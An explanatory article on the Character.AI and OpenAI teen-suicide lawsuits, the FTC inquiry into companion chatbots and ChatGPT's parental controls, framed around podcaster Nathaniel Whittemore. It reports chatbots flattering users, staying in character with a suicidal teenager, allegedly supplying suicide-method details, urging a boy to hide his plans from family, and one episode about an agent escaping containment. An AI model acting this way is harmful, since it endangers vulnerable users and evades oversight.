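# Nathaniel Whittemore on AI companions, teen safety and the chatbot mental-health lawsuits

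## Whittemore's show and the background to the lawsuits

Nathaniel Whittemore, who goes by NLW, hosts The AI Daily Brief, a podcast of AI news and analysis, and runs Superintelligent, a company that helps businesses adopt AI. Since autumn 2024, several American families have sued chatbot makers over harm to teenagers. The two best-known suits concern suicides. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose app lets users talk with invented characters, after the death of her 14-year-old son. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, after the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) called it the first such suit against the company. Fortune (2025) reported that by October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, was questioning seven companies about how their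 chatbots affect children.

### The AI Daily Brief

Whittemore came to AI from start-ups and podcasting. According to AI Engineer's biography, *Nathaniel Whittemore (NLW)*, he studied history at Northwestern University, edited a publication on social entrepreneurship for Change.org, worked at the education investment firm Learn Capital, and then hosted The Breakdown, a daily podcast on cryptocurrency and macroeconomics. The biography lists no work in law, medicine or child safety. In an interview on *The Committed Innovator*, a podcast from the consulting firm McKinsey, he described himself as mainly a "builder–operator" and said that was why he had "never had the journalist tag."

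Whittemore has published the show since 4 April 2023. It began as The AI Breakdown, and one directory still lists it as *The AI Daily Brief (Formerly The AI Breakdown)*. Both names were in use for part of 2024. Every's July 2024 profile, *How a Top Podcaster Rides the AI Wave*, used the new name, but the standard text at the end of The AI Daily Brief's show notes still used the old one in October. Garcia sued that month, so any coverage the show gave her case at the time may be listed under either name.

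Whittemore's *The AI Daily Brief* comes out six days a week, mostly in episodes of about half an hour, and had reached 1,003 episodes by 12 June 2026. An undated chart placed it sixth among technology podcasts in the United States and 195th among all podcasts there, and Rephonic, a podcast database, shows an average of 4.5 stars from about 3,000 ratings, but these figures don't show how many people listen. In late 2025 the show presented a survey of what companies gain from AI, with more than 1,200 respondents and some 5,000 examples, which gives a better idea of who its listeners are. AI Engineer explains that the respondents were volunteers from an audience already interested in AI, and that Whittemore treats their answers as directional, not as representative of business at large.

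In a typical episode of *The AI Daily Brief*, Whittemore runs through a handful of short headlines and spends the rest of the time on one subject, usually arguing a position on it. The episode of 27 August 2026 was mainly about an OpenAI agent that had escaped containment, and its headlines included Apple's computers and a new agent from Perplexity. Regulation can come up in either part. In December 2025, the fallout from a White House order blocking state AI laws was a headline in an episode mainly about reusable instructions for AI agents.

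Some episodes replace the headlines with practical advice, and others round up a week's news. Whittemore also does "reading and discussion" episodes, such as one from 13 October 2024 based on an essay by the investment firm Sequoia. Quoting their transcripts requires care, because a sentence may come from the essay rather than from Whittemore.

Whether a lawsuit appears as a headline or in a main segment affects how much anyone can attribute to Whittemore. A headline shares a few minutes with several other stories, so it shows that he thought the case worth reporting and perhaps includes a passing reaction. A main segment has room for reasons and objections, which a reader can test, but even there the time is short. The chapter list for *The 5 Debates Shaping AI* (2026), a 25-minute episode of The AI Daily Brief, allots five or six minutes to each of the first two debates and three to advertisements.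 A lawsuit's absence from the show is also weak evidence, because Whittemore told McKinsey that he reviews practically everything that happens in AI, including what he leaves out.

The record of Whittemore's remarks on these lawsuits is patchy. The show is spoken, and for most episodes the readily available text is a show note of a few sentences that summarises the episode rather than quoting it. Outside services carry transcripts of some episodes. The show notes for mid-December 2025, 7 to 11 June 2026 and the week from 27 August 2026 list no chatbot-harm lawsuit as a headline or main subject, but neither the Garcia nor the Raine suit was filed in those periods. The AI Daily Brief's newsletter follows the show's format, with a link to the episode and then the headlines. It may not fill the gap, because the titles in its archive seem to jump from mid-2024 to late 2025, and both families sued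 in between.

### Sponsors and Superintelligent

Advertising pays for the free version of the show, and Whittemore sells an ad-free version for $2.99 a month. The sponsors sell mostly to businesses. In late summer 2026 they included the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, the cloud company Rackspace, the coding company Blitzy and AssemblyAI, which makes tools for voice applications. StationLM's *Nathaniel Whittemore*, a page of automated episode summaries, also lists him as a co-host of KPMG's own podcast, You Can With AI. In December 2025 The AI Daily Brief carried advertisements for the Gemini models made by Google, which is a defendant in Garcia's suit.

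Whittemore started his other business, Superintelligent, in 2023 to teach people to use AI tools through video tutorials. It now helps large companies plan their use of AI. Its main product is an audit in which voice agents interview a client's employees about their work, and software then recommends where the client could use AI. The show's notes advertise the audit as well as training courses for executives. Whittemore told McKinsey that the podcast and Superintelligent are independent companies, and also that "the podcast is the funnel for Superintelligent", meaning that it brings in customers and gives the company credibility.

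### Companions, confidants and flattery

A companion chatbot is designed to act as a friend, partner or fictional character and to keep up a relationship with the user. Character.AI is the main example in the lawsuits. Its users pick from a vast range of characters or write their own, and can invent a persona for themselves, so both sides of the conversation are playing a part. In 2023 the company put average use at two hours a day, according to The Dispatch's *AI Chatbots and Product Liability, Explained* (2025). A general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT is a tool for many tasks, and a session can end when the task is done.

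Companion apps and general-purpose chatbots both run on a language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce a plausible continuation of the text it receives. Developers make them different through further training, hidden instructions that set a character and tone, and features that bring the user back. People can also use a general-purpose chatbot as a companion. Fortune (2025), citing his parents' complaint, reported that Adam Raine first used ChatGPT for homework and practical matters and later confided in it about his mental health. In a statement quoted by Axios, the head of Common Sense Media, a group that advises families on technology, called the use of general-purpose chatbots for mental-health advice "unacceptably risky for teens".

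Experts were already warning in December 2024 that companion apps can addict teenagers, encourage self-harm and expose minors to adult content (Axios, 2024). Some researchers feared that companions would draw unhappy young people further away from family and friends, according to Michigan Public (2024). It also found users on a Reddit forum describing love for Character.AI's characters or obsession with them, despite a notice in the app that everything a character says should be treated as fiction. These reports are reasons for worry, but they don't establish how often such harm happens, and a forum of enthusiasts is a poor sample of users.

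Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with and validate the user, even when the user is wrong or agreeing is harmful. It comes largely from training, in which developers have people compare answers and then adjust the model towards the ones they prefer. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so the model can learn to agree. The result is mild flattery when a user shares a plan for a birthday party, but sycophancy can also confirm a user's belief that nobody else understands them.

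Olson (2025), in *ChatGPT Is Just Too Dangerous for Teenagers*, describes another lawsuit, brought by Jacob Irwin, a 30-year-old in Wisconsin. Irwin showed ChatGPT a theory of faster-than-light travel, and the chatbot praised it as one of the most robust systems ever proposed. His suit alleges that such flattery, which is easy to check against a chat log, helped push him into a psychotic episode. The Raines likewise blame their son's death on sycophancy and on the humanlike manner of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time.

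Long conversations make these problems worse. A model bases each reply on the developer's instructions and as much of the conversation as it can take in. At the start, the instructions and safety training have a strong influence, and the model will usually respond to a plain statement of suicidal intent with a crisis line. After hundreds of messages, most of the text it works from is the conversation itself, with its established intimacy or running story, and a plausible continuation is more of the same. Developers have also tended to train and test safeguards on short exchanges, so models have less training in breaking off long ones.

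Long conversations are also harder for software that screens messages one at a time. A message that looks harmless alone may alarm someone who remembers what the user wrote three weeks earlier, and by then the earlier message may be outside the text the model can process. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The parties have to prove from the logs how far that happened in a given case.

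### What the families must prove

In a wrongful-death suit, relatives bring a civil claim that someone's fault caused a death. The court can award money but cannot convict anyone, and the family only has to show that its account is more likely true than not. The suits against chatbot makers generally combine two theories of fault.

To prove negligence, the family must show that the company owed the user reasonable care and failed to take it, that the failure caused the death, and that loss resulted. Product liability concerns the product rather than the company's conduct. According to The Dispatch, this liability is "strict", meaning that a maker is liable for harm from a defective product however hard it tried to prevent the harm. A flawed design or a missing warning can count as a defect. Courts commonly ask whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect,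 or whether a safer design was feasible, so plaintiffs tend to propose one. Garcia's suit proposed limiting the app to adults, adding conspicuous warnings, or making the characters seem less human.

Strict liability applies only to products, and it isn't obvious that a chatbot is one. The law has usually defined products as tangible goods, which excludes ideas and words. Courts refused to treat the video game Mortal Kombat and the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons as products when families blamed them for deaths, because the complaint in each case was about the game's content. In more recent suits over Lyft and Grindr, courts separated an app's design from the expression it carries and allowed claims about the design. Judge Anne Conway drew the same line in Garcia's case in May 2025. Plaintiffs therefore have a strong reason to attribute what a chatbot wrote to how the company built it.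 The Raines do so in their complaint, where they attribute their son's death to "deliberate design choices".

Conway was ruling on a motion to dismiss. At that stage a judge assumes everything in the complaint is true and decides only whether the plaintiff could win if so. A family whose case survives the motion can gather evidence but has not yet proved its claims.

One of chatbot makers' two usual defences is free speech. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the power of the government, including courts, to penalise expression. A chatbot has no constitutional rights, so Character.AI relied partly on its users' right to receive what the chatbot produces, and Conway accepted that it could do so. The harder question was whether the output counts as speech. Courts look for an intent to convey a particular message and a strong likelihood that the audience will understand it. The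 defendants compared their characters to video games, which the Supreme Court protects. The comparison has some force because people do use these apps to make fiction, but nobody at Character.AI chose the chatbot's lines in advance, as a game's writers do. Conway was not persuaded, at that stage, that "words strung together by an LLM are speech" (an LLM is a large language model). The question is far from settled, and the show notes for *Tech check*, a podcast episode from the free-speech group FIRE, list a brief that the group proposed to file in support of an appeal.

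The other defence is based on the user's own conduct or prior condition, and is mainly about causation. A company may argue that the user was already ill or in distress, broke the terms of use, or got round the safeguards, and that the death would have happened anyway. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold one party responsible for another's suicide, often treating it as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation. They make exceptions, for example where the defendant had a special duty to protect the person or wrongfully caused the person's mental state. In most states a jury can also reduce the award to reflect the user's share of the fault, and it judges a teenager's choices by what is reasonable at that age.

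A company whose fault made an existing illness worse can still be liable for the added harm, under the long-standing rule that a defendant takes the victim as it finds them. Liability then depends largely on what the company could have foreseen, so Garcia's complaint alleges that the defendants knew of the dangers to young users and failed to warn them.

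## The Character.AI lawsuits and the FTC inquiry into companion chatbots

Garcia filed her complaint in federal court in Orlando on 22 October 2024, after the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. He had started using Character.AI in April 2023, around his fourteenth birthday, and became most attached to a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from Game of Thrones. Over the following months, according to his mother, he withdrew from the family, left the school basketball team and began falling asleep in class. A therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder but didn't know about the app. Setzer died in February 2024, moments after a last exchange with the character.

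### Garcia's complaint

The central allegation, as Nover summarised it for GZERO Media, was that Setzer had told the chatbot in several ways that he was suicidal, and that it stayed in character throughout and never gave him a crisis line. In their last exchange, he wrote about coming home to the character, and it asked him to. Those words could appear in any romance and were alarming only because of the earlier messages.

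Garcia blamed the app's design for her son's attachment. The characters wrote in the first person, and the app showed moving dots before a reply, as if someone were typing. Some characters insisted they were real people, and one claimed to be a licensed therapist. Several had sexual conversations with him. The company had listed the app in Apple's store as suitable for children 12 and over, and raised the rating to 17 only after his death.

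She claimed strict liability and negligence for both the defective design and the missing warnings. She also argued that the sexual conversations broke Florida laws protecting minors, that passing off characters as people and therapists was a deceptive trade practice, and that the company had profited unjustly from her son's data. Another claim, intentional infliction of emotional distress, requires outrageous conduct and is much harder to prove than negligence.

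Gülen (2024), in *Character AI in legal trouble after 14-year-old's devastating loss*, reported that Garcia was suing Character.AI's two founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, as well as the company. Both had worked on conversational AI at Google before they started Character.AI in 2021, and Google rehired them in August 2024 in a deal that also licensed the company's technology to Google. Garcia sued Google too, alleging that it had supplied a component of a defective product and had knowingly helped the start-up bring the product to market. Google responded that the two companies were separate and that it had never designed or managed Character.AI's models.

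Character.AI expressed its condolences and announced new safeguards on the day of the suit, including a crisis-line message triggered by certain phrases and a notice after an hour of use. It also disputed part of the evidence. Users can rewrite a character's replies, and the company said Setzer himself had written the most sexually explicit ones. If so, that weakens the claim about sexual content but not the claim that the app failed to respond to a suicidal child.

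### The ruling of May 2025

Judge Conway ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss on 21 May 2025. She held that Character.AI is a product where Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app, but not where they arise from the ideas or expression in it.

A failure to check ages is clearly on the design side of that line, but a character's affectionate tone is harder to place. On Grindr, users write the messages and the company designs the system that connects them, so a court can consider the messages and the design separately. Character.AI's own model writes half of the conversation, and its tone is both expression that the user reads and a result of how the company trained it. Conway did not have to sort every allegation at that stage. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects, which was enough for the product claims to go ahead.

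Conway was not yet persuaded that the chatbot's output is speech, but she did not rule that it isn't. The defendants could still raise the defence again with evidence about how the model produces its replies and how people use them. Some coverage left this out. The show notes for N2K Networks' *When AI serves up trouble* (2025), a podcast episode on technology law, describe the judge as "rejecting" the claim that the messages are protected speech. The companies lost the motion, but this description suggests that she had settled the constitutional question.

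Whether the chatbot's output is speech may also matter less than the headlines implied. Even if it were, Garcia could still have pressed claims that don't depend on the answer, such as the one about the missing age check. And one trial judge's order doesn't bind other courts, so another judge could reach the opposite conclusion.

Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let the main claims proceed. She kept Google in the case because she found it plausible that Google had supplied a component of the app and assisted the start-up. The founders had argued that a Florida court had no authority over them personally, and she gave Garcia time to gather evidence on that point.

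Whittemore published 30 episodes between 23 May and 29 June 2025, beginning two days after the ruling. Most were about new models, coding tools and the use of AI in companies, and none mentions Character.AI in its title or short description. He may still have discussed the case among an episode's headlines, or in an episode on the day of the ruling or the day after. His enthusiasm for AI at work, which is clear from these titles and descriptions, is weak evidence of what he thinks about the ruling, the other suits, the ban for minors or the FTC's orders.

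The show was already running Google's advertisements for Gemini by late June, a month after Conway had kept the company in the case. The advertisements are a reason to ask whether Whittemore disclosed the sponsorship in any discussion of Google's liability, though they aren't evidence of influence.

### The Texas suit and later cases

Two Texas families had sued Character.AI in December 2024, seven weeks after Garcia did. Their children were alive, so they brought product-liability claims but no wrongful-death claim. The children were a 17-year-old boy with autism and an 11-year-old girl who, according to the complaint, had started using the app at nine and encountered sexual content there. The families asked the court to take the app offline until the company fixed the alleged defects.

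The most widely reported evidence was a message that a chatbot character sent the boy after his parents had limited his screen time. Axios described it as encouraging him to kill them. In the screenshot, the character says it is sometimes not surprised to read about children killing their parents after years of abuse, and that it has no hope for his parents. The message is not an instruction to kill them, but it is still an alarming thing for a company's product to send to an angry teenager. It is also a good example of sycophancy, because the character agreed with his grievance and exaggerated it.

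Character.AI lets users edit its chatbots' replies, but the families' lawyers told Michigan Public that nobody had altered the chat logs in the complaint. One of the lawyers, Meetali Jain, who also represents Garcia, called it "preposterous" to advertise the service as appropriate for young teenagers. The company wouldn't discuss the suit but said it had a separate model for teenagers that made sensitive or suggestive replies less likely.

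The boy's mother later described his decline in written testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025). He downloaded the app in 2023, and within months he had panic attacks every day, became paranoid, harmed himself and had homicidal thoughts. He stopped eating and bathing, and lost 20 pounds. A parent is a good witness to such a change and its timing, but is less able to show what caused it, because mental illness often begins in adolescence and a teenager may turn to a chatbot because he is already unhappy. The chat logs are better evidence of the cause, since they can show whether the conversations became darker before his mental health declined.

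She also told the senators that Character.AI had tried to force the dispute into arbitration, a private hearing in place of a public trial. The company argued that her son had accepted its terms of service at 15, and that those terms limited its liability to $100. Minors can usually cancel their contracts, so the argument was open to challenge, but litigating it can delay a case for a long time before any court considers the harm.

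The Social Media Victims Law Center, which also represents Garcia, filed three more lawsuits for families that month, around the time of the Senate hearing, according to the show notes of Scrolling 2 Death, a podcast for parents. One concerned Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado who died by suicide in November 2023, three months before Setzer. Google was again a defendant.

In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) cites court documents showing that the agreement covered Garcia's suit and those of other families. The cases came from Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides linked*, reported that the deal was "in principle", meaning the parties still had to complete the paperwork. The filings did not disclose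 the terms.

A settlement ends a dispute without a ruling on who was right. Companies settle weak claims to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial, and strong claims to avoid losing, so an outsider can't infer fault from Google and Character.AI's decision to settle. Families have their own reasons to settle, including avoiding years of appeals and a public trial about a dead child's private messages.

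The outcome fell short of what Garcia's supporters had hoped for from her case. The introduction to Center for Humane Technology's *What Can We Do About Abusive AI Companions Like Character.AI?* (2024), an interview with Jain, presented the suit as able to force the whole industry to change its practices. A verdict might have done that, and so might an appeal court's ruling on whether a chatbot is a product. Conway had set the trial for November 2026, but the families' cases ended without a verdict, and no judge went further into their legal questions than she did in her order on the motions to dismiss. Other companies can study that order, but it doesn't show how a jury would weigh a chatbot's part in a suicide.

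The families' settlement doesn't bind state governments. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI the same month under consumer-protection law. That law lets a state seek penalties and product changes without proving that the product caused a particular death, which was the hardest part of Garcia's case.

Some press accounts also connect Character.AI with violence not covered by these suits. JURIST mentions the 15-year-old who shot people at a Wisconsin school in December 2024, because researchers later found that she had used the app. Millions of teenagers use it, so some who later commit violence will have had accounts, and an account alone is very weak evidence that the app contributed.

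### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors

On 29 October 2025, before the settlement, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November, a much larger change than the safeguards of 2024. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) linked the decision to the suits and to pressure from regulators. Two senators had introduced the GUARD Act, a bill to ban AI companions for minors, that same week.

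The company first limited minors to two hours of chat a day, then lowered the limit in steps until the cut-off. Users of all ages averaged 70 to 80 minutes a day in the app, so the first limit affected only the heavier users. They were also the most likely to depend on a character, and the gradual reduction gave them some time to adjust.

Teenagers could still create videos, stories and streams with the characters after the ban, according to AI for Education's *Character.AI Bans Minors from Using Companion Bots*. Using these features is more like making things than confiding in someone. Allowing them makes sense given the lawsuits, which were about long private conversations in which a character responded to whatever the child wrote. A story has a plot and an end, though a determined teenager may find ways to turn one into a conversation.

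The ban works only if the company knows who is under 18. Before the ban, it had relied mainly on the date of birth users entered, which a child can easily falsify. Character.AI said it would use its own age prediction, along with checks by outside firms such as Persona, which can verify age from a selfie or an identity document. Age prediction requires nothing from most users, but it mistakes some adults for children and some children for adults. A strict threshold means many adults have to prove their age, while a loose one lets more children through, especially those who write like adults. Document checks are more accurate, but they require people to hand over sensitive data to use an app where they may have discussed very private things.

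Child-safety advocates praised the decision, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about the age checks and about harms that an age limit wouldn't prevent. Adults can become dependent on a companion too, and a teenager who loses one app can move to another with weaker rules. Jain objected that the company had not dealt with how suddenly losing a character they depended on would affect young people. This is awkward for both sides, because if the attachments were as strong as the lawsuits allege, ending them could itself do harm.

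Many young users were angry or grieving. Some had talked to the same characters every day and described them as a comfort. Their distress shows that they lost something they valued, but not that the chats were good for them, because people also miss things that harm them. The loss affected teenagers who had come to no harm as well as those at risk, and nobody had good figures on the size of either group.

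The ban resembles one of the safer designs Garcia had proposed, an app limited to adults, but it would have helped her little at trial. Federal rules of evidence generally prevent a plaintiff from using a later improvement to prove that the earlier product was defective, since companies might otherwise put off repairs. If the company had denied that such a limit was feasible, she could have used the ban to show that it was.

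### The FTC's orders

On 11 September 2025, seven weeks before the ban, the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they deal with the effects of their chatbots on children and teenagers. The companies were Alphabet (Google's parent), Character Technologies (the maker of Character.AI), Meta and its subsidiary Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and xAI (FTC, 2025). Only Character.AI had built its whole business on companion chatbots. OpenAI's inclusion shows that the agency was also interested in general-purpose chatbots that people use as companions.

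The FTC's questions address many of the same issues as the lawsuits. The agency asked how the companies make money from users' engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for harm before and after release. It also asked what they tell parents about the risks, how they enforce their age limits, what they do with personal information from conversations, and how they comply with the federal children's privacy rule. That rule requires a parent's consent before a service collects data from a child under 13, as the girl in the Texas suit was.

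These orders were issued under section 6(b) of the FTC Act. A company has to answer one, and the FTC can go to court if it refuses. The answers can include internal test results and usage data that a family would otherwise struggle to get through a lawsuit, and the agency can compare them across companies, which no single plaintiff can do. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) told clients to expect demands for detailed data on product features, engagement and internal governance.

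The FTC cannot use a 6(b) order to fine a company or make it change its product. In its announcement, the agency describes 6(b) as an authority for studies without "a specific law enforcement purpose", so AI for Education's reference to "an FTC investigation" makes the inquiry sound more accusatory than it was. The FTC can still open a separate investigation if the answers suggest that a company broke the law.

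The three commissioners voted unanimously to issue the orders. Chairman Andrew Ferguson said the study would help the agency understand how companies develop their products and protect children. He also spoke of keeping the United States in the lead in AI. Protecting children and keeping that lead can conflict, for instance if the evidence supported strict limits on what companies may offer teenagers.

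Such a study usually produces a public report. Lennett (2025) noted in *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* that the orders allow a broad study without an enforcement action, and the FTC gave no date for finishing it. DLA Piper warned that collecting the answers, writing a report and getting approval to publish it often takes years. The FTC sent similar orders to nine social-media and video companies in December 2020 and published its findings in September 2024. At that pace, the chatbot report would appear in mid-2029.

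## Raine v. OpenAI and ChatGPT's parental controls

Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, filed their complaint in San Francisco Superior Court on 26 August. They sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, and employees and investors whose names they did not yet know. Garcia's case concerned an app made for role-play, but Adam used a general-purpose chatbot that most people use for practical help. His parents therefore also have to explain how it became his confidant and why OpenAI is responsible for that.

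### The complaint

Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, according to the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025). He asked about geometry, chemical formulas, Spanish verbs, driving rules and whether a biochemistry degree could lead to medical school. In late autumn he wrote that he felt lonely and joyless, and had felt nothing after his dog and grandmother died. ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and offered to talk more. A kind adult might have answered similarly. The Raines object that ChatGPT did not suggest a mental-health professional and kept giving Adam reasons to return.

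In December Adam wrote that the thought of suicide calmed him when he was anxious, and ChatGPT replied that many anxious people find comfort in such thoughts. From January, the Raines allege, it answered his questions about methods, sometimes adding a perfunctory mention of crisis resources. Days before his death it offered to draft a suicide note. When Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans so that someone would stop him, ChatGPT asked him to keep it out of sight and added, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." That exchange may be the most damaging for OpenAI.

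The Raines attribute Adam's dependence on ChatGPT to the design of GPT-4o. Its memory feature, on by default, saved personal details and used them in later conversations. The model wrote in the first person, with phrases such as "I'm here for you", and was sycophantic, responding to each new disclosure with approval. These features all have ordinary uses, and memory, for example, saves a student from describing the same course twice. But the memory feature had also recorded that Adam was 16, which makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that the system had no sign he was a child.

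To show that OpenAI knew about the sycophancy, the Raines quote its admission that GPT-4o had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous." The admission was about an update OpenAI released in late April 2025, after Adam's death, so it is weaker evidence about the version he used.

The Raines also blame a hurried launch. Altman allegedly brought GPT-4o's release forward to 13 May 2024, a day before a Google event, and overruled staff who wanted more time to look for ways the model could cause harm. Citing press reports, the Raines say OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. They argue that the rush also left contradictions in the Model Spec, OpenAI's rulebook for the model's behaviour, under which ChatGPT had to refuse requests about self-harm but also assume good intentions and not ask users what they meant.

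The contradiction in the rulebook bears more directly on Adam's death than the shortened testing does. He started using ChatGPT four months after the launch and died seven months later, so OpenAI had time to fix problems the early tests had missed. Some of the staff criticism in the complaint also comes from a team that evaluates catastrophic risks, and it isn't clear that another month of that team's work would have covered a teenager's conversations about suicide. The Raines will need evidence that a particular fault remained from the launch until the spring of 2025.

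Their strongest figures come from OpenAI's moderation system, software that scores messages for harmful content. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* lists 377 messages flagged for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. Yet the system gave a self-harm score of zero to the last photograph Adam sent, which showed his preparations. The Raines also argue that OpenAI knew how to make ChatGPT refuse requests, since it firmly refused those for copyrighted books.

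The Raines present these scores as a record that OpenAI's systems made in real time. But the family sued before any exchange of evidence, and OpenAI offers its moderation tool to outside developers, so the family's lawyers may have run the chat logs through it afterwards. In that case the scores would show what the software could detect, but not what OpenAI had detected while Adam was alive. OpenAI's internal records could show when the scores were made.

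The family brings strict-liability and negligence claims over ChatGPT's design and missing warnings, a wrongful-death claim for the parents' own loss, and a "survival" claim for what Adam suffered before he died. They also sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets plaintiffs base a civil claim on a business's breach of other laws. The Raines cite the crime of deliberately encouraging a suicide and the rules against practising psychology without a licence. Deliberate encouragement is difficult to prove when software wrote the words. Whether the licensing rules apply depends on what ChatGPT was doing when it discussed Adam's feelings. Ryan McBain, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, told Fortune (2025) that it is ambiguous whether chatbots offer treatment, advice or companionship.

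Besides damages, the Raines want a court order that would make OpenAI verify every ChatGPT user's age, require parental consent and controls for minors, and warn users about psychological dependency. ChatGPT would have to end any conversation about self-harm or suicide methods and tell parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts. An independent monitor would audit OpenAI every quarter.

### OpenAI's answer and the chat logs

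OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025 and denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. According to Insurance Journal (2025), the company said Adam had told ChatGPT about recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it. The company also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had described people around him ignoring his requests for help.

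OpenAI also blamed Adam's "misuse" of the product. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI denies ChatGPT's responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen's suicide* says the company relied on its terms of use, which prohibited asking for advice about self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was faulting Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act."

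Misuse is usually a good defence only if the maker could not have foreseen it. OpenAI had written rules for conversations about suicide and trained ChatGPT to offer helplines, so it expected some users to raise the subject. The terms of use may still support an argument that Adam shared the blame, though the law makes allowance for his age.

His earlier suicidal thoughts are a more serious problem for the family. They suggest that he might have died without ChatGPT, and there is no way to test what would have happened in those seven months without it. But the Raines don't have to prove that ChatGPT was the only cause. Their complaint relies on California's test, under which the defendant's fault must have been a "substantial factor" in the death. OpenAI's evidence also weakens its own case, because it comes from what Adam told ChatGPT, and the more clearly he described his history, the more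 warning the system had.

A single ChatGPT reply could contain both a helpline number and an invitation to keep talking, so OpenAI can cite the logs to show that it referred the user to help, while the Raines can cite them to show that it prolonged a conversation that should have ended. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to respond this way. A member of its safety team, quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, said that users find it jarring when a chatbot cuts them off after they mention suicide, so the model keeps the conversation going while directing them to help.

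There is a good argument for continuing the conversation, since a person cut off at a moment of crisis may feel rejected. But it doesn't justify answering questions about suicide methods, which a chatbot can refuse while still responding with sympathy. The Raines could therefore win their argument about what ChatGPT told their son even if the court rejects their argument about ending conversations.

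The totals don't resolve the dispute either. According to the complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did. That total may include many of the referrals OpenAI relies on, because messages recommending a suicide-prevention line also contain the word. OpenAI's figure of more than 100 referrals doesn't account for their timing or context. They would be little help if most came in the winter and they became rare in April, or if ChatGPT answered a dangerous question in the same message.

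In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said the family's complaint used "selective portions" of the chats that needed more context. One example is ChatGPT's reply after Adam compared it with his brother. ChatGPT told him that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see," and the complaint's introduction quotes the reply to show ChatGPT displacing his family. PolitiFact found that the introduction quotes 39 of the reply's 384 words. The rest may soften the passage, but the quoted words would still be a troubling thing to write to a lonely teenager.

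OpenAI had submitted the transcripts under seal. In a 17 December update, OpenAI said the Raines had chosen to keep only part of them sealed and that it would follow the court's decision on the rest.

### Safeguards in long conversations

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT might point someone to a helpline when they first mention suicide but, after many messages, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. This fits the Raines' account that Adam eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day with ChatGPT. But OpenAI was describing the product in general, so its admission doesn't establish which of ChatGPT's replies to Adam went wrong for this reason.

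OpenAI's test results point to the same weakness. The Raines cite the company's August 2025 safety report for GPT-5. Testers had earlier given GPT-4o one harmful question at a time, and it scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions. It did worse when testers used conversations with several turns, as real users do. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026), OpenAI said it had developed new evaluations that simulate extended conversations about mental health.

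### How the parental controls work

Within days of the suit, OpenAI promised parental controls and an emergency contact for teenagers, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *ChatGPT pulled teen into a ‘dark and hopeless place’* (2025). At that point, out of concern for users' privacy, the company did not refer self-harm cases to the police. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) announced on 29 September that the controls were available to all ChatGPT users.

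A parent or teenager can invite the other to link their ChatGPT accounts. Once the other person accepts, ChatGPT applies stricter content rules to the teenager's account, which reduce graphic material and sexual, romantic or violent role-play. Only the parent can turn these rules off.

From their own account, parents can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and disable its voice mode, image generation and memory. They can also keep the teenager's conversations out of OpenAI's training data. A day after the launch, OpenAI added settings for its video app, Sora, that let parents block direct messages and stop the continuous feed of videos. The memory control relates most closely to the Raines' complaint, but a parent who thinks of ChatGPT as a homework tool has little reason to turn memory off.

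Software looks for signs that a teenager may be thinking of self-harm, and a small team of trained reviewers examines what it flags. If the reviewers see signs of acute distress, OpenAI alerts the parent by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parent has opted out. The parent learns that there may be a problem but is not shown the conversation.

Human review is useful because few teenagers are in crisis at any moment, so even accurate software would raise many false alarms. But review takes time, which can delay help in an emergency. Platformer's *ChatGPT adds parental controls* described the alerts as a balance between teenagers' safety and their privacy. Full transcripts would give parents more to act on, but they might stop teenagers from confiding in anything that reports to their parents. For a teenager whose distress comes from home, even a brief alert could make matters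 worse.

A teenager can easily avoid these controls. Unlinking the account notifies the parent, but logging out doesn't, and ChatGPT works without an account. A teenager can also open a second account or use another company's chatbot. Family IT Guy (2025), a podcast for parents, named logging out as a main flaw and objected that parents don't even get summaries of conversations. Its host called the system a public-relations exercise. That is a critic's opinion of OpenAI's motives, but anyone can check the point about logging out.

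The controls would have helped Adam only if his family had linked their accounts. If they had, reviewers would have had many chances to warn his parents, because moderation software could flag hundreds of the messages. But in September 2024 he was asking about geometry, and the Raines say they had no reason to suspect that ChatGPT was dangerous. Parents who already worry are the most likely to set up optional controls, so the controls tend to miss families like the Raines.

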